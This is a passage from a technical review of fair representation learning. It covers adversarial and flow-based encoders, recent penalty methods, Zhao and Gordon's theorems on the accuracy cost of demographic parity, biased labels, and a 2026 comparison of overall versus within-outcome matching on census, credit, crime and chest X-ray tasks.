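In 2015 Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey proposed replacing the fixed distance with a second network that learns where the groups differ. An encoder $f$ computes $Z$, a classifier $g$ predicts the label from $Z$, and an adversary $h$ guesses the group from $Z$. An optional decoder $k$ rebuilds the input. In the notation of Madras and colleagues, the networks solve

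$$\min_{f,g,k}\;\max_{h}\;\; \alpha L_C\big(g(Z), Y\big) + \beta L_{Dec}\big(k(Z, A), X\big) + \gamma L_{Adv}\big(h(Z), A\big).$$

The adversary's weights move to raise $L_{Adv}$, its score for guessing groups, while the weights of the other networks move to lower the total.

Edwards and Storkey scored the adversary by cross-entropy over all the rows. When one group is much larger, as with race in Adult, that group dominates the score. Madras and colleagues average within each group first:

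$$L_{Adv} = 1 - \sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x,a) \in D_i} \big|h(Z) - a\big|,$$

where $D_i$ is the set of people in group $i$. For yes-or-no guesses, this score is the $1 - 2e$ of McNamara and colleagues, with the adversary's own average error rate as $e$. A real adversary scores less than the best possible one, so the encoder trains against an underestimate of the total variation distance. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label $Y$, and the averages run over the four combinations of group and label.

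A small linear example can show the two halves of a training step. Let $Z = x_1 + w x_2$, where $x_1$ has the same distribution in both groups and $x_2$ averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The adversary's guess is $h = c + vZ$, with $c$ and $v$ small enough to keep $h$ between 0 and 1. Its score is then $v \times w$, the slope of its guess times the difference in mean $Z$ between the groups. The example starts from $w = 0.8$ and $v = 0.3$, which give a score of 0.24, and uses $\alpha = \gamma = 1$, no decoder and a step size of 0.1.

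1. The adversary stays fixed while the encoder and classifier move. Raising $w$ would raise the adversary's score by 0.3 per unit. Suppose it would also cut the prediction loss by 0.1 per unit, because $x_2$ carries some information about repayment. The net slope is 0.2, so $w$ falls by 0.02 to 0.78 and the adversary's score falls to 0.234.
2. The encoder and classifier stay fixed while the adversary moves. The slope of its score with respect to $v$ is $w$, or 0.78, so $v$ rises to 0.378 and the score climbs to 0.295.

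Training repeats these two moves thousands of times. The example suggests why the procedure is unstable. Without the prediction loss, $w$ falls at a rate set by $v$, while $v$ rises at a rate set by $w$. When $w$ reaches zero and the group means match, $v$ is at its largest, so $w$ keeps falling below zero. $w$ and $v$ then circle the solution instead of settling on it.

Madras and colleagues tested their encoder on Adult by freezing it and training a new classifier on $Z$ with no fairness term. At small gaps, the encoder trained for a given fairness criterion tended to give the best accuracy under that criterion. On demographic parity, that encoder also did better than the cross-entropy version. At larger gaps the ranking was inconsistent, which they attributed to unstable training.

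Their more informative experiment used health insurance records of about 60,000 patients, with age as the sensitive attribute. They trained an encoder without information about ten medical conditions, froze it, and then trained new classifiers to predict each condition. The equalized odds gap, the sum of the differences between age groups in false positive and false negative rates, averaged 0.16 across the ten conditions. Ordinary models trained directly on each condition averaged 0.26. When the adversary had seen only the original task's labels and predictions instead of $Z$, the average was 0.25. Matching the representation therefore reduced the gap on new tasks more than matching the predictions did, although a new probe could still predict a patient's age group slightly better than chance.

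### One invertible encoder per group

Balunović and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on the strength of the adversary. For that they needed the density of $Z$ in each group, which an ordinary network does not provide because many inputs can lead to the same $Z$. They therefore used normalizing flows, which are invertible, and trained a separate one for each group. If $p_a$ is the density of the inputs in group $a$ and $f_a$ is that group's encoder, then

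$$\log p_{Z_a}(z) = \log p_a\big(f_a^{-1}(z)\big) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f_a^{-1}(z)}{\partial z} \right|.$$

The determinant accounts for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes space around $z$. The two densities together give the total variation distance.

That distance has no useful gradient, so training minimises a substitute. Each step encodes a batch from each group and computes

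$$L = \gamma(L_0 + L_1) + (1 - \gamma) L_{clf}, \qquad L_0 = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \big[\log p_{Z_0}(z_0^j) - \log p_{Z_1}(z_0^j)\big],$$

with $L_1$ the same expression with the groups swapped and $L_{clf}$ the classification loss. $L_0 + L_1$ estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, and a quarter of the true value is at least the square of the total variation distance.

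A toy example in the paper shows why separate encoders can help. Group 0 forms two clusters around $(-3, 3)$ and $(3, 3)$, and group 1 forms two around $(-3, -3)$ and $(3, -3)$. The label is 1 when the two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying group 1's coordinates by −1 puts its clusters exactly on top of group 0's, and the sign of the first coordinate then predicts the label almost perfectly in both groups, so matching them doesn't reduce accuracy here. However, the encoder must know each person's group when it makes a decision, which Sinigaglia and colleagues object to on privacy grounds. Two applicants with identical files can also get different representations because one is a man and the other a woman.

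The columns of Adult and COMPAS are all categories after preprocessing, so Balunović and colleagues could match the groups without a flow. They rank every possible profile by its probability within each group, then pair profiles of the same rank, so that the most common profile among women shares a representation with the most common profile among men. They prove that no other one-to-one pairing gives a smaller distance. Because this pairing ignores labels, it can match a likely high earner with a likely low earner. A second version pairs profiles only within the same predicted label, and the method chooses between the two versions at random, with $\gamma$ setting the odds.

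On Adult, the guarantee was that no adversary could guess the group with more than 61.1% accuracy, while the income classifier was 84.4% accurate. Three adversarial methods reached about 86% on income but had no such guarantee. An accuracy limit of 61.1% corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.22, so any classifier using this $Z$ could have a demographic parity gap of up to 0.22. Liu and colleagues measured a gap of 0.165 between men and women for an ordinary network on Adult, with different preprocessing. Since an ordinary income classifier already stays within the guarantee, it is mainly useful against a buyer of the data who sets out to discriminate.

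On health records, the flows cut the demographic parity gap from 0.39 to 0.08 with a 3.9% loss of accuracy. The Crime data were much harder. The task is to predict whether a community's violent crime rate is above the median, and race, the sensitive attribute, is strongly related to that rate. As Balunović and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the distance fell from 1.00 to 0.53 while accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%, but reducing the distance to 0.23 lowered accuracy to 69%.

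The guarantee holds only for the estimated input densities, and it is usually impossible to compute how far these are from the true ones. Balunović and colleagues found that adversaries trained on real data stayed within the bounds, but they acknowledge that the harm from poor density estimates is largely unexplored.

### Two methods from 2025

The characteristic function method, which Sinigaglia and colleagues published in May 2025, needs neither an adversary nor a person's group at decision time. Its loss is

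$$L = L_C + \alpha \sum_{s} \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big|\varphi_{\mathcal{N}}(t_j) - \hat{\varphi}_{Z \mid s}(t_j)\big|^2,$$

where $\varphi_{\mathcal{N}}$ is the characteristic function of a standard normal distribution, $\hat{\varphi}_{Z \mid s}$ is group $s$'s own, estimated from the batch, and the $t_j$ are $k$ randomly drawn frequencies. A cheaper variant pulls only the mean and variance of each coordinate towards those of a standard normal.

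On Adult, both versions predicted income with 85.0% accuracy. Neural-network probes predicted a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of 56.6% for the full method and 57.5% for the variant, against 59.6% for fair normalizing flows. The method was therefore slightly ahead on both measures. Some gap between the groups remained, because a probe with a balanced accuracy of 56.6% is itself a classifier that gives men and women positive predictions at rates 0.13 apart. The income classifier may have had a smaller gap, but Sinigaglia and colleagues report neither its demographic parity gap nor its equalized odds gap.

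They also report 74.6% accuracy on German credit, compared with 72.0% for the variational fair autoencoder and 69.0% for a trivial baseline. The dataset has only 1,000 records, and accuracy measured on a test set of 200 would have a standard error of about three percentage points, so the lead is weak evidence of higher accuracy. The penalty worked best when $Z$ had only one to three coordinates, and Sinigaglia and colleagues expect it to be less effective in many dimensions.

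In December 2025 Liu and colleagues published the Cauchy-Schwarz regularizer, which leaves $Z$ alone and penalises the difference between the groups' distributions of predicted scores:

$$L = L_{BCE} + \alpha D_{CS}\big(P(\hat{Y} \mid A{=}0),\, P(\hat{Y} \mid A{=}1)\big) + \frac{\beta}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2.$$

$L_{BCE}$ is the usual prediction loss, and the last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. They compared this method with ordinary training and four other penalties on ten random splits of each dataset. Of the four, only the MMD penalty acts on $Z$. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the demographic parity gap, then the difference in true positive rates.

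| Data and groups | Ordinary training | MMD penalty on $Z$ | Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.6%, 0.165, 0.084 | 81.9%, 0.025, 0.175 | 83.3%, 0.024, 0.023 |
| Adult, race | 84.4%, 0.135, 0.093 | 83.1%, 0.026, 0.033 | 83.5%, 0.022, 0.004 |
| COMPAS, sex | 66.9%, 0.132, 0.114 | 64.8%, 0.031, 0.032 | 64.3%, 0.013, 0.004 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.0%, 0.172, 0.194 | 64.4%, 0.044, 0.056 | 65.6%, 0.018, 0.015 |
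| ACS income, sex | 82.0%, 0.103, 0.021 | 80.9%, 0.025, 0.049 | 81.9%, 0.008, 0.009 |
| ACS income, race | 81.2%, 0.101, 0.074 | 80.2%, 0.015, 0.040 | 80.8%, 0.008, 0.014 |
| ACS travel time, sex | 66.2%, 0.083, 0.051 | 64.5%, 0.012, 0.021 | 65.7%, 0.002, 0.008 |
| ACS travel time, race | 66.4%, 0.093, 0.062 | 65.7%, 0.040, 0.016 | 65.2%, 0.006, 0.014 |

Both penalties lowered the demographic parity gap in every row, by 57% to 86% for MMD and 84% to 98% for Cauchy-Schwarz. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty also lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points. An adversarial baseline, which Liu and colleagues ran only on Adult, did badly. Its accuracy fell to 81.6%, and its gap averaged 0.163, with a standard deviation of 0.075 across runs.

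On Adult, the MMD penalty and two of the others doubled the difference in true positive rate between men and women. About 31% of the men in Adult and 11% of the women earn over $50,000, so a model that gives both sexes the same rate of positive predictions has to miss more high-earning men or wrongly label more low-earning women as high earners. The Cauchy-Schwarz model seems to avoid this, with gaps near 0.02 in both positive predictions and true positive rates, but the table leaves out false positives. If both sexes had the same rate of positive predictions and a true positive rate of 0.5, correct positive predictions would cover 15.5% of the men and 5.5% of the women. The share of women wrongly predicted to be high earners would then have to be ten percentage points higher than the share of men. Consistent with this, the supplementary results show that among people whom the Cauchy-Schwarz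 model predicted to be high earners, the share who really were differed between the sexes by 0.32. A low score on the paper's "EO" (equal opportunity) measure is therefore not evidence of equalized odds.

Some of the figures for Adult are also hard to reconcile. When Liu and colleagues varied the kernel width in their penalty, the width they recommend gave a demographic parity gap of 0.203, larger than with ordinary training and about eight times the gap in their main results. The smallest widths gave gaps of 0.034 and 0.043, but accuracy was 24.8%, the same as predicting a high income for everybody. They call these small gaps misleading. The other penalties in the comparison also lowered the demographic parity gap, so that general finding doesn't depend on this method, but the method's lead over them is less certain.

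### Whether a weaker classifier would do as well

A classifier that has learned less about income also tends to treat men and women more alike, so some of the improvement might come from lost accuracy alone. The obvious control is to degrade the ordinary model until it is only as accurate as the penalised one, then compare their gaps. Liu and colleagues compare the penalties with each other at equal accuracy, and their penalty usually gives the smallest gap, but they don't run this control.

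A rough version of this control needs only the published averages. Replacing a random 22% of the ordinary model's predictions on Adult with "under $50,000" lowers accuracy to 83.3%, the same as with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, and shrinks the gap between men and women from 0.165 to 0.129. Replacing 36% matches the MMD model's accuracy and shrinks the gap to 0.106. By this estimate, lost accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the reduction under the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty and two-fifths of it under MMD. These fractions may be too low, because a stricter cut-off might shrink the gap more than random replacement does for the same loss of accuracy.

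### Whether the gap in the representation closed

A penalty on predictions need not change $Z$ much, because training can reduce the penalty by adjusting the network's last layer so that predictions don't depend on the directions in which the groups differ. Liu and colleagues still conclude from t-SNE plots that their method learns representations in which the groups are indistinguishable.

One of their supplementary figures gives evidence to the contrary. After training with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult, the average predicted scores of men and women who were actually high earners still differed by 0.15. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is computed from $Z$ alone, so the total variation distance between the representations of high-earning men and high-earning women was at least 0.15. The penalty targeted the overall distribution rather than the distribution within each income label,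 but the gap means that $Z$ did not fully hide sex among high earners.

The MMD baseline tests the original argument better because it penalises group differences in $Z$ directly, and the gap in decisions did fall. But Liu and colleagues report neither the MMD after training nor any probe scores, so the size of the change in $Z$ is unknown. Sinigaglia and colleagues report probe scores for $Z$ but no gaps in decisions. Neither paper therefore shows how much a given reduction in the representation gap reduces the gap in decisions.

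## When groups have different base rates: a proof that matching costs accuracy

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, both penalties lowered accuracy on every dataset. A better training method might avoid some of that loss, but Zhao and Gordon proved that when base rates differ, any classifier that approves both groups at the same rate must make a minimum number of mistakes.

### The theorem and its proof

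Write $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the base rates, and $\text{Err}_0$ and $\text{Err}_1$ for the share of wrong decisions in each group. If the demographic parity gap is zero, then

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

The proof uses the total variation distance between 0-or-1 variables. The distribution of such a variable depends only on its share of ones, so the distance between two of them is the absolute difference between those shares. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that the bank approves.

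1. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality: a route with stops on the way is never shorter than the direct one. Going from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$ with stops at $r_0$ and $r_1$ gives $|\pi_0 - \pi_1| \le |\pi_0 - r_0| + |r_0 - r_1| + |r_1 - \pi_1|$.
2. The middle term, $|r_0 - r_1|$, is the demographic parity gap, which is zero by assumption.
3. Each of the other two terms is at most that group's error rate. If 30% of a group would repay and the bank approves 20%, it must have wrongly refused at least 10% of the group. It may have made more mistakes than that, because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cancel out in the approval rate but both count as errors.

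Suppose 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 would repay. The table shows the fewest errors the bank can make at various approval rates.

| Share approved in both groups | Lowest error rate, group 0 | Lowest error rate, group 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The sum is never below 0.20, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.10 or more. The theorem doesn't determine which group that is. If the bank approves 10% of each group, it refuses two-thirds of the people in group 0 who would repay. If it approves 30%, it makes no mistakes in group 0 but lends to people in group 1 who will default. Parikh and colleagues note that the entire loss of accuracy may fall on one group.

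A bank that wants high overall accuracy will make its errors on the smaller group. If group 1 makes up a tenth of applicants, approving 30% of each group gives an overall error rate of 2%, while approving 10% gives 18%, so the bank chooses the larger group's base rate. Here, the minority's errors are loans to people who can't repay them. If the base rates were swapped, the bank would refuse two-thirds of the minority's creditworthy applicants, and its overall accuracy would still be 98%.

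This lower bound can't be raised without failing in some cases. Suppose everyone in group 1 would repay and nobody in group 0 would. Approving everybody satisfies demographic parity, and the two groups' error rates sum to exactly 1, the difference in base rates. In a 2022 extended version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon use the best unconstrained classifiers to construct a randomized classifier that is as accurate as demographic parity allows. They also extend the bound to more than two groups, where it has no simple formula but can be computed with a linear program.

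### How large a gap accuracy requires

Real classifiers rarely satisfy demographic parity exactly. Without that assumption, the middle term of the triangle inequality stays in the proof. It is at most the total variation distance between the groups' representations, by the bound proved at the start, and so

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1| - d_{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and a distance of 0.05 between the groups' representations, the groups' errors must sum to at least 0.15. Zhao and Gordon prove similar results for the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances, but these are weaker when the representations match exactly. In that case, with the same base rates, the Jensen-Shannon version shows only that the errors sum to at least 0.02, instead of 0.20.

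Rearranging the inequality gives the smallest representation gap that an accurate classifier can have:

$$d_{TV}(P_0, P_1) \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1| - (\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1).$$

A classifier with a 2% error rate in each group needs a gap of at least 0.16, and a perfect one needs at least 0.20. Accuracy therefore requires some difference between the groups' representations, so finding one is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

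This doesn't justify gaps of every size. A representation that contained only the bank's final yes or no would allow the same decisions, and its gap would equal the demographic parity gap. If the hidden layer has a gap of 0.9 and the approval rates differ by 0.2, most of the gap is unnecessary for those decisions.

The theorem requires little or no gap for a less accurate classifier. The bank in the first example had base rates of 0.80 and 0.50 and error rates of 0.12 and 0.15. Its errors sum to 0.27, so the theorem requires a gap of only 0.03. Exact demographic parity would require the errors to sum to at least 0.30, an increase of 0.03. If a classifier's errors already sum to more than the base-rate difference, the theorem doesn't show that matching would reduce its accuracy.

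### When matching equalizes error rates

Zhao and Gordon also prove a result in favour of matching, which concerns accuracy parity (equal error rates). Let $h_a^*$ be the best decision rule for group $a$, which predicts whichever label is more common in that group among people with the same input. Let $n_a$, the noise, be this rule's error rate in its own group. Then every classifier $h$ satisfies

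$$|\text{Err}_0 - \text{Err}_1| \;\le\; n_0 + n_1 + d_{TV}(X_0, X_1) + \min_{a}\, \mathbb{E}_a\,|h_0^* - h_1^*|,$$

where $X_0$ and $X_1$ are the inputs of the two groups. The last term is the share of people for whom the two best rules give different answers, measured in whichever group makes it smaller.

The proof replaces each group's error rate with the rate at which $h$ disagrees with that group's best rule, which changes the error rate by at most $n_a$. It then uses one group's best rule for both groups, which adds at most the last term. The inputs where $h$ disagrees with this shared rule form a region whose probability differs between the groups by at most the total variation distance. So if there is little noise and nearly the same rule is best for both groups, bringing the distributions together also brings the error rates together.

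The inequality resembles results in domain adaptation, the study of how well models trained on one population perform on another. If group 0 is the population that supplied the training data and group 1 is the new one, the theorem limits how much the error rate can change between them. Zhao and Gordon say the proof of their first theorem could also be useful in domain adaptation.

The theorem is less helpful for fair representation learning than it looks. Zhao and Gordon state it for the inputs $X$. To apply it to $Z$, one must recalculate the noise and the best rules from $Z$, and matching changes both. Suppose $Z$ has exactly the same distribution in both groups. The share of positive predictions from group $a$'s best rule is within $n_a$ of that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, then either the noise is large or the two rules give different answers for many people. In symbols,

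$$n_0 + n_1 + \mathbb{E}\,|h_0^* - h_1^*| \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1|.$$

So even with perfect matching, the upper bound on the difference in error rates is at least the difference in base rates. If the base rates are 0.30 and 0.10, the bound is at least 0.20. It can guarantee similar error rates only when the base rates are close, which is also when the minimum error implied by the first theorem is small.

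### The experiment on Adult

Zhao and Gordon tested both results on the Adult census data, with 30,162 people for training and 15,060 for testing. The base rates of men and women differed by 0.197. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict income, then added an adversary trained to predict sex from the last hidden layer. The first column below is the weight on the adversary's loss.

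| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Difference between them | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed 83% of the demographic parity gap and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Increasing the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.004.

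The sums and differences also show how much accuracy each group lost. Between the first row and the last, the error rate rose from about 19.5% to 23.6% for men and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. The increases are similar in percentage points, but women's error rate grew by more than half and men's by about a fifth.

These results are consistent with Zhao and Gordon's theory, as they say, but the theorem did not predict this loss of accuracy. The ordinary network's errors already summed to 0.275, well above the 0.197 that exact parity requires. In the last row, the approximate version requires a sum of at least 0.169, less than half the measured 0.360. The extra errors may come from noise in the data, which can raise the error needed for parity above the theorem's minimum, or from adversarial training that removed more information than necessary. Parikh and colleagues later looked for the predicted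 loss of accuracy across seven prediction tasks.

The demographic parity gap fell by 85%, but the difference in error rates, which measures accuracy parity, barely changed and rose again in the last row. A reviewer of Zhao and Gordon's paper noticed that a row they added during review continued the trend in errors but not in accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon attribute the slow improvement to noise and to differences between the best rules for men and women, which are the other terms in their inequality.

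### Whether errors against biased labels are a real cost

Both theorems measure errors against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. McNamara and colleagues mention this as a reason to prefer demographic parity when past decisions were biased, since demographic parity doesn't use the labels.

Suppose the labels are the decisions of past loan officers, and 30% of each group is actually creditworthy. The officers accepted all the creditworthy people in group 0 but only a third of those in group 1, so the recorded base rates are 0.30 and 0.10. A classifier that approves exactly the creditworthy people makes no real mistakes, but measured against the records, its error rate in group 1 is 0.20. A classifier that reproduces the records exactly would wrongly refuse 20% of group 1. The loss of accuracy that the theorem predicts in this case comes entirely from the bad labels.

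But if biased labels account for only part of the difference in base rates, only part of the loss in accuracy disappears. The proof works for any labels, including the true ones, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates, measured against the true labels, sum to at least the difference in true base rates. If the true base rates were 0.30 and 0.20, these error rates would sum to at least 0.10. The records aren't enough to determine how much of the difference is real, because biased officers and a true difference can produce the same data. Determining this requires outside evidence, such as the repayment history of people the officers would have refused.

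Demographic parity also corrects only how many people the bank approves, and a model that learns from biased verdicts may still approve the wrong people. Suppose the creditworthy people whom the officers refused in group 1 all had short credit histories. The model learns to rank applicants with short histories last. When matching raises the approval rate in group 1 to 30%, the additional approvals go to people with long histories who will default. The bank wrongly refuses 20% of the group and wrongly approves another 20%, so the real error rate is 0.40, twice the rate if the bank had copied the officers. If the officers had refused people at random, the model's ranking would be more useful and matching could help.

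Labels can also be correct and still reflect injustice. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, McNamara (2019) distinguishes this case from discriminatory record-keeping. Some groups may reoffend more often because of long-term structural disadvantage, and a court that equalizes only error rates may reinforce that disadvantage by jailing more of their members. This is a serious argument for demographic parity, but a court that releases someone who then commits another crime has still made a mistake with a victim. Supporters of parity in this case have to argue that a more equal outcome justifies such mistakes.

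In medicine the reply is often weak. Parikh and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which affects very few men. Biopsies would show nearly the same difference between the sexes as the records do.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that when the training and test data come from the same distribution, removing group information that ordinary training would have encoded always harms performance. Matching can therefore improve performance only if the training data differ from the data used to evaluate the model. Correcting biased labels creates one such difference, and the effect of matching depends on what causes the difference.

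### The added cost of not trusting the bank

Zhao and Gordon presented their theorem as the first quantitative result on this trade-off. In the paper's reviews, published by the conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer disagreed and pointed to earlier work by Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, built on that work to identify a separate drawback. They compare their earlier arrangement, in which the bank sees only the credit bureau's cleaned data, with one in which the bank sees the original data and makes its own trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

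The goal in both arrangements is to minimise $R_Y - \lambda R_S$. Here $R_Y$ is a weighted error rate for predicting repayment, and $R_S$ is the same kind of error rate when the decision is used as a guess at the applicant's group. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on fairness. The cost of mistrust is how much the lowest achievable value rises when the bank has only the cleaned data. It is never negative, because a bank with the original data can ignore the extra information.

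McNamara gives an example with two equally common types of applicant. Type 1 has a 60% chance of belonging to group 1, and type 2 has a 40% chance. With equal weights on both kinds of mistake and $\lambda = 1$, the best rule approves applicants whose chance of repaying is at least as high as their chance of belonging to group 1. The bureau hides group membership by making the two types identical in the cleaned data.

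- If the chances of repaying are 70% and 90%, the bank would approve both types anyway. The cleaned data lead to the same decisions, and the cost is zero.
- If the chances are 30% and 50%, the bank would refuse type 1 and approve type 2. In the cleaned data, everyone has a 40% chance of repaying and a 50% chance of belonging to group 1, so the bank refuses them all. The cost is 0.05.

Cleaning loses no accuracy when it merges only people who would have received the same decision. The bureau can't check this directly without repayment records. But if the chances of repaying and of belonging to a group both change gradually with the data, the loss in accuracy is at most a constant times the average distance between people's original and cleaned records. The bureau can measure that distance itself.

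In return, the cleaned data limit how much a bank can discriminate. The maximum ratio between the two groups' approval rates depends on the value of $Z$ that reveals the most about group membership. Suppose half of all applicants belong to group 1, but 90% of those with one particular value do. A bank that approves only applicants with that value approves group 1 at nine times the rate of group 0, however rare the value is. A bank that doesn't want to discriminate has to work with the same restricted data, which is why McNamara and colleagues recommend the approach for users who cannot be trusted with group information.

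In their 2017 experiments, McNamara and colleagues increased the weight on hiding sex in Adult, where the groups' base rates differ by 0.197, and race in COMPAS, where they differ by 0.148. The cost of mistrust rose as the cleaned data moved further from the original data, but the error in predicting income or reoffending rose only slightly, especially on Adult. They suggest that other information, unrelated to the sensitive attribute, was enough to predict the label. The small increase in error is also compatible with Zhao and Gordon's theorem, which implies extra errors only for a classifier that makes few to begin with.

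## Matching overall or within each outcome: a 2026 comparison on seven prediction tasks

The loss of accuracy in Zhao and Gordon's theorem comes from giving equal approval rates to groups with different base rates. Matching within each outcome doesn't require equal approval rates. Parikh and colleagues worked out which fairness criteria each kind of matching rules out, then tested both kinds on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks.

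### What each kind of matching rules out

By the earlier formula, the demographic parity gap under equalized odds is zero only if the base rates are equal or the decision is unrelated to the outcome. When neither is true, overall matching must violate equalized odds, and within-outcome matching must violate demographic parity.

Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, cover decisions that satisfy neither criterion exactly. For a single decision rule, their inequality amounts to

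$$\Delta_{DP} \;\ge\; |\pi_0 - \pi_1|\,\beta - \delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate in group 1. $\delta$ is the absolute value of the weighted average of the differences between the groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, where the weights are the shares of repayers and defaulters in group 0. If the base rates are 0.60 and 0.20 and $\beta$ is 0.5, and a bank approves both groups at the same rate, then the groups' true positive rates or false positive rates must differ by at least 0.20.

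This conflict depends on the label being yes or no. With more labels it doesn't always arise, although Parikh and colleagues claim it does whenever base rates differ. Suppose 30% of borrowers in group 0 pay on time, 40% pay late and 30% default, while in group 1 the proportions are 40%, 20% and 40%. If a score is high for everyone who pays on time, a random half of those who pay late and nobody who defaults, it is high for 50% of each group. People with the same label have the same chance of a high score in both groups, so the score satisfies both criteria and is still informative.

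Overall matching conflicts with calibration by group whenever base rates differ, even if the score is useless. A calibrated score averages to the base rate in each group, but overall matching gives both groups the same average.

Within-outcome matching conflicts with calibration for a different reason. Suppose the base rate of repayment is 0.30 in group 0 and 0.10 in group 1, and some value of $Z$ is seven times as common among repayers as among defaulters in both groups. For an applicant with that value, the odds of repaying rise from 3:7 to 3:1 in group 0 and from 1:9 to 7:9 in group 1. These are chances of 75% and 44%, but the classifier gives both applicants the same score, which must be wrong for at least one of them. The only exception is a $Z$ that separates repayers from defaulters perfectly, which Parikh and colleagues exclude by assuming that every combination of group, score and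 label can occur.

For all these results, Parikh and colleagues also assume that both the score and the label depend on the group. Under overall matching the score can't depend on the group, so the assumption is wrong as printed. The proofs work if the label depends on the group and, for the conflict with equalized odds, the score is also related to the label.

The conflicts with calibration apply to scores, and a cut-off can sometimes avoid them. Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that decisions based on calibrated scores can have equal error rates. A bank that only needs equalized odds in its decisions therefore doesn't need to meet the much stricter requirement of matching $Z$.

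Zhao and colleagues used within-outcome matching before 2026. They trained an encoder against two adversaries, one predicting the group among people with a positive label and the other among people with a negative label. They trained the classifier to minimise the sum of the false positive and false negative rates instead of the overall error rate. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same two rates, and neither group's overall error rate can exceed their sum, so a small sum keeps errors low in both groups. On a balanced dataset, the method was more accurate than other fair representation methods. On an imbalanced dataset, it was the only method that equalized the groups' error rates, but it lost accuracy.

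### The experiment

Two of the tabular datasets, Adult and COMPAS, are familiar from earlier work. The Dutch census task is to predict who has a high-level occupation, and the Taiwan credit task is to predict who will default next month. The groups in both are women and men. In Communities and Crime, the crime data from the earlier experiment with flows, the groups are places with larger and smaller Black populations. The X-rays come from CheXpert, a large public collection. The two X-ray tasks are to detect edema and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the groups are again women and men.

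Parikh and colleagues made four versions of each tabular dataset: one with the original base rates, one with equal base rates, and two in which they removed half or three-quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. They ran 30 configurations per version with three random seeds each, for a total of 1,800 runs. The 60 X-ray runs covered both tasks, with three seeds each for ordinary training and for three matching methods at three strengths.

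The main comparison used normalizing flows, the invertible encoders of Balunović and colleagues, at the strongest setting and with half the positives removed. That left base rates of 0.20 for women and 0.62 for men in the Dutch training data. In the edema test data they were 0.21 and 0.31. Parikh and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on representations of people who were not in the main model's training data, and reported the highest AUC. Each model used one cut-off for both groups, chosen to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data.

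Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then overall matching, then within-outcome matching. The calibration gap compares how far the average score is from the actual rate in each group.

| Task | Task AUC | Probe AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.93, 0.58, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 | 0.02, 0.23, 0.15 |
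| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.77, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.44, 0.23 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.55, 0.74 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.55, 0.29 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.63, 0.52, 0.54 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.08, 0.11, 0.09 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.68, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.13, 0.24, 0.20 |
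| Edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.10, 0.07 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.98, 0.64, 0.62 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.07, 0.05 |

The Dutch results illustrate the theory most clearly. Overall matching nearly eliminated the demographic parity gap, but the equalized odds gap rose sixfold and the task AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.71. On average, the scores overestimated women's chance of a high-level occupation by 22 percentage points and underestimated men's by the same amount. Within-outcome matching produced the smallest equalized odds gap and kept almost all the accuracy, but it left the demographic parity gap nearly as large as before.

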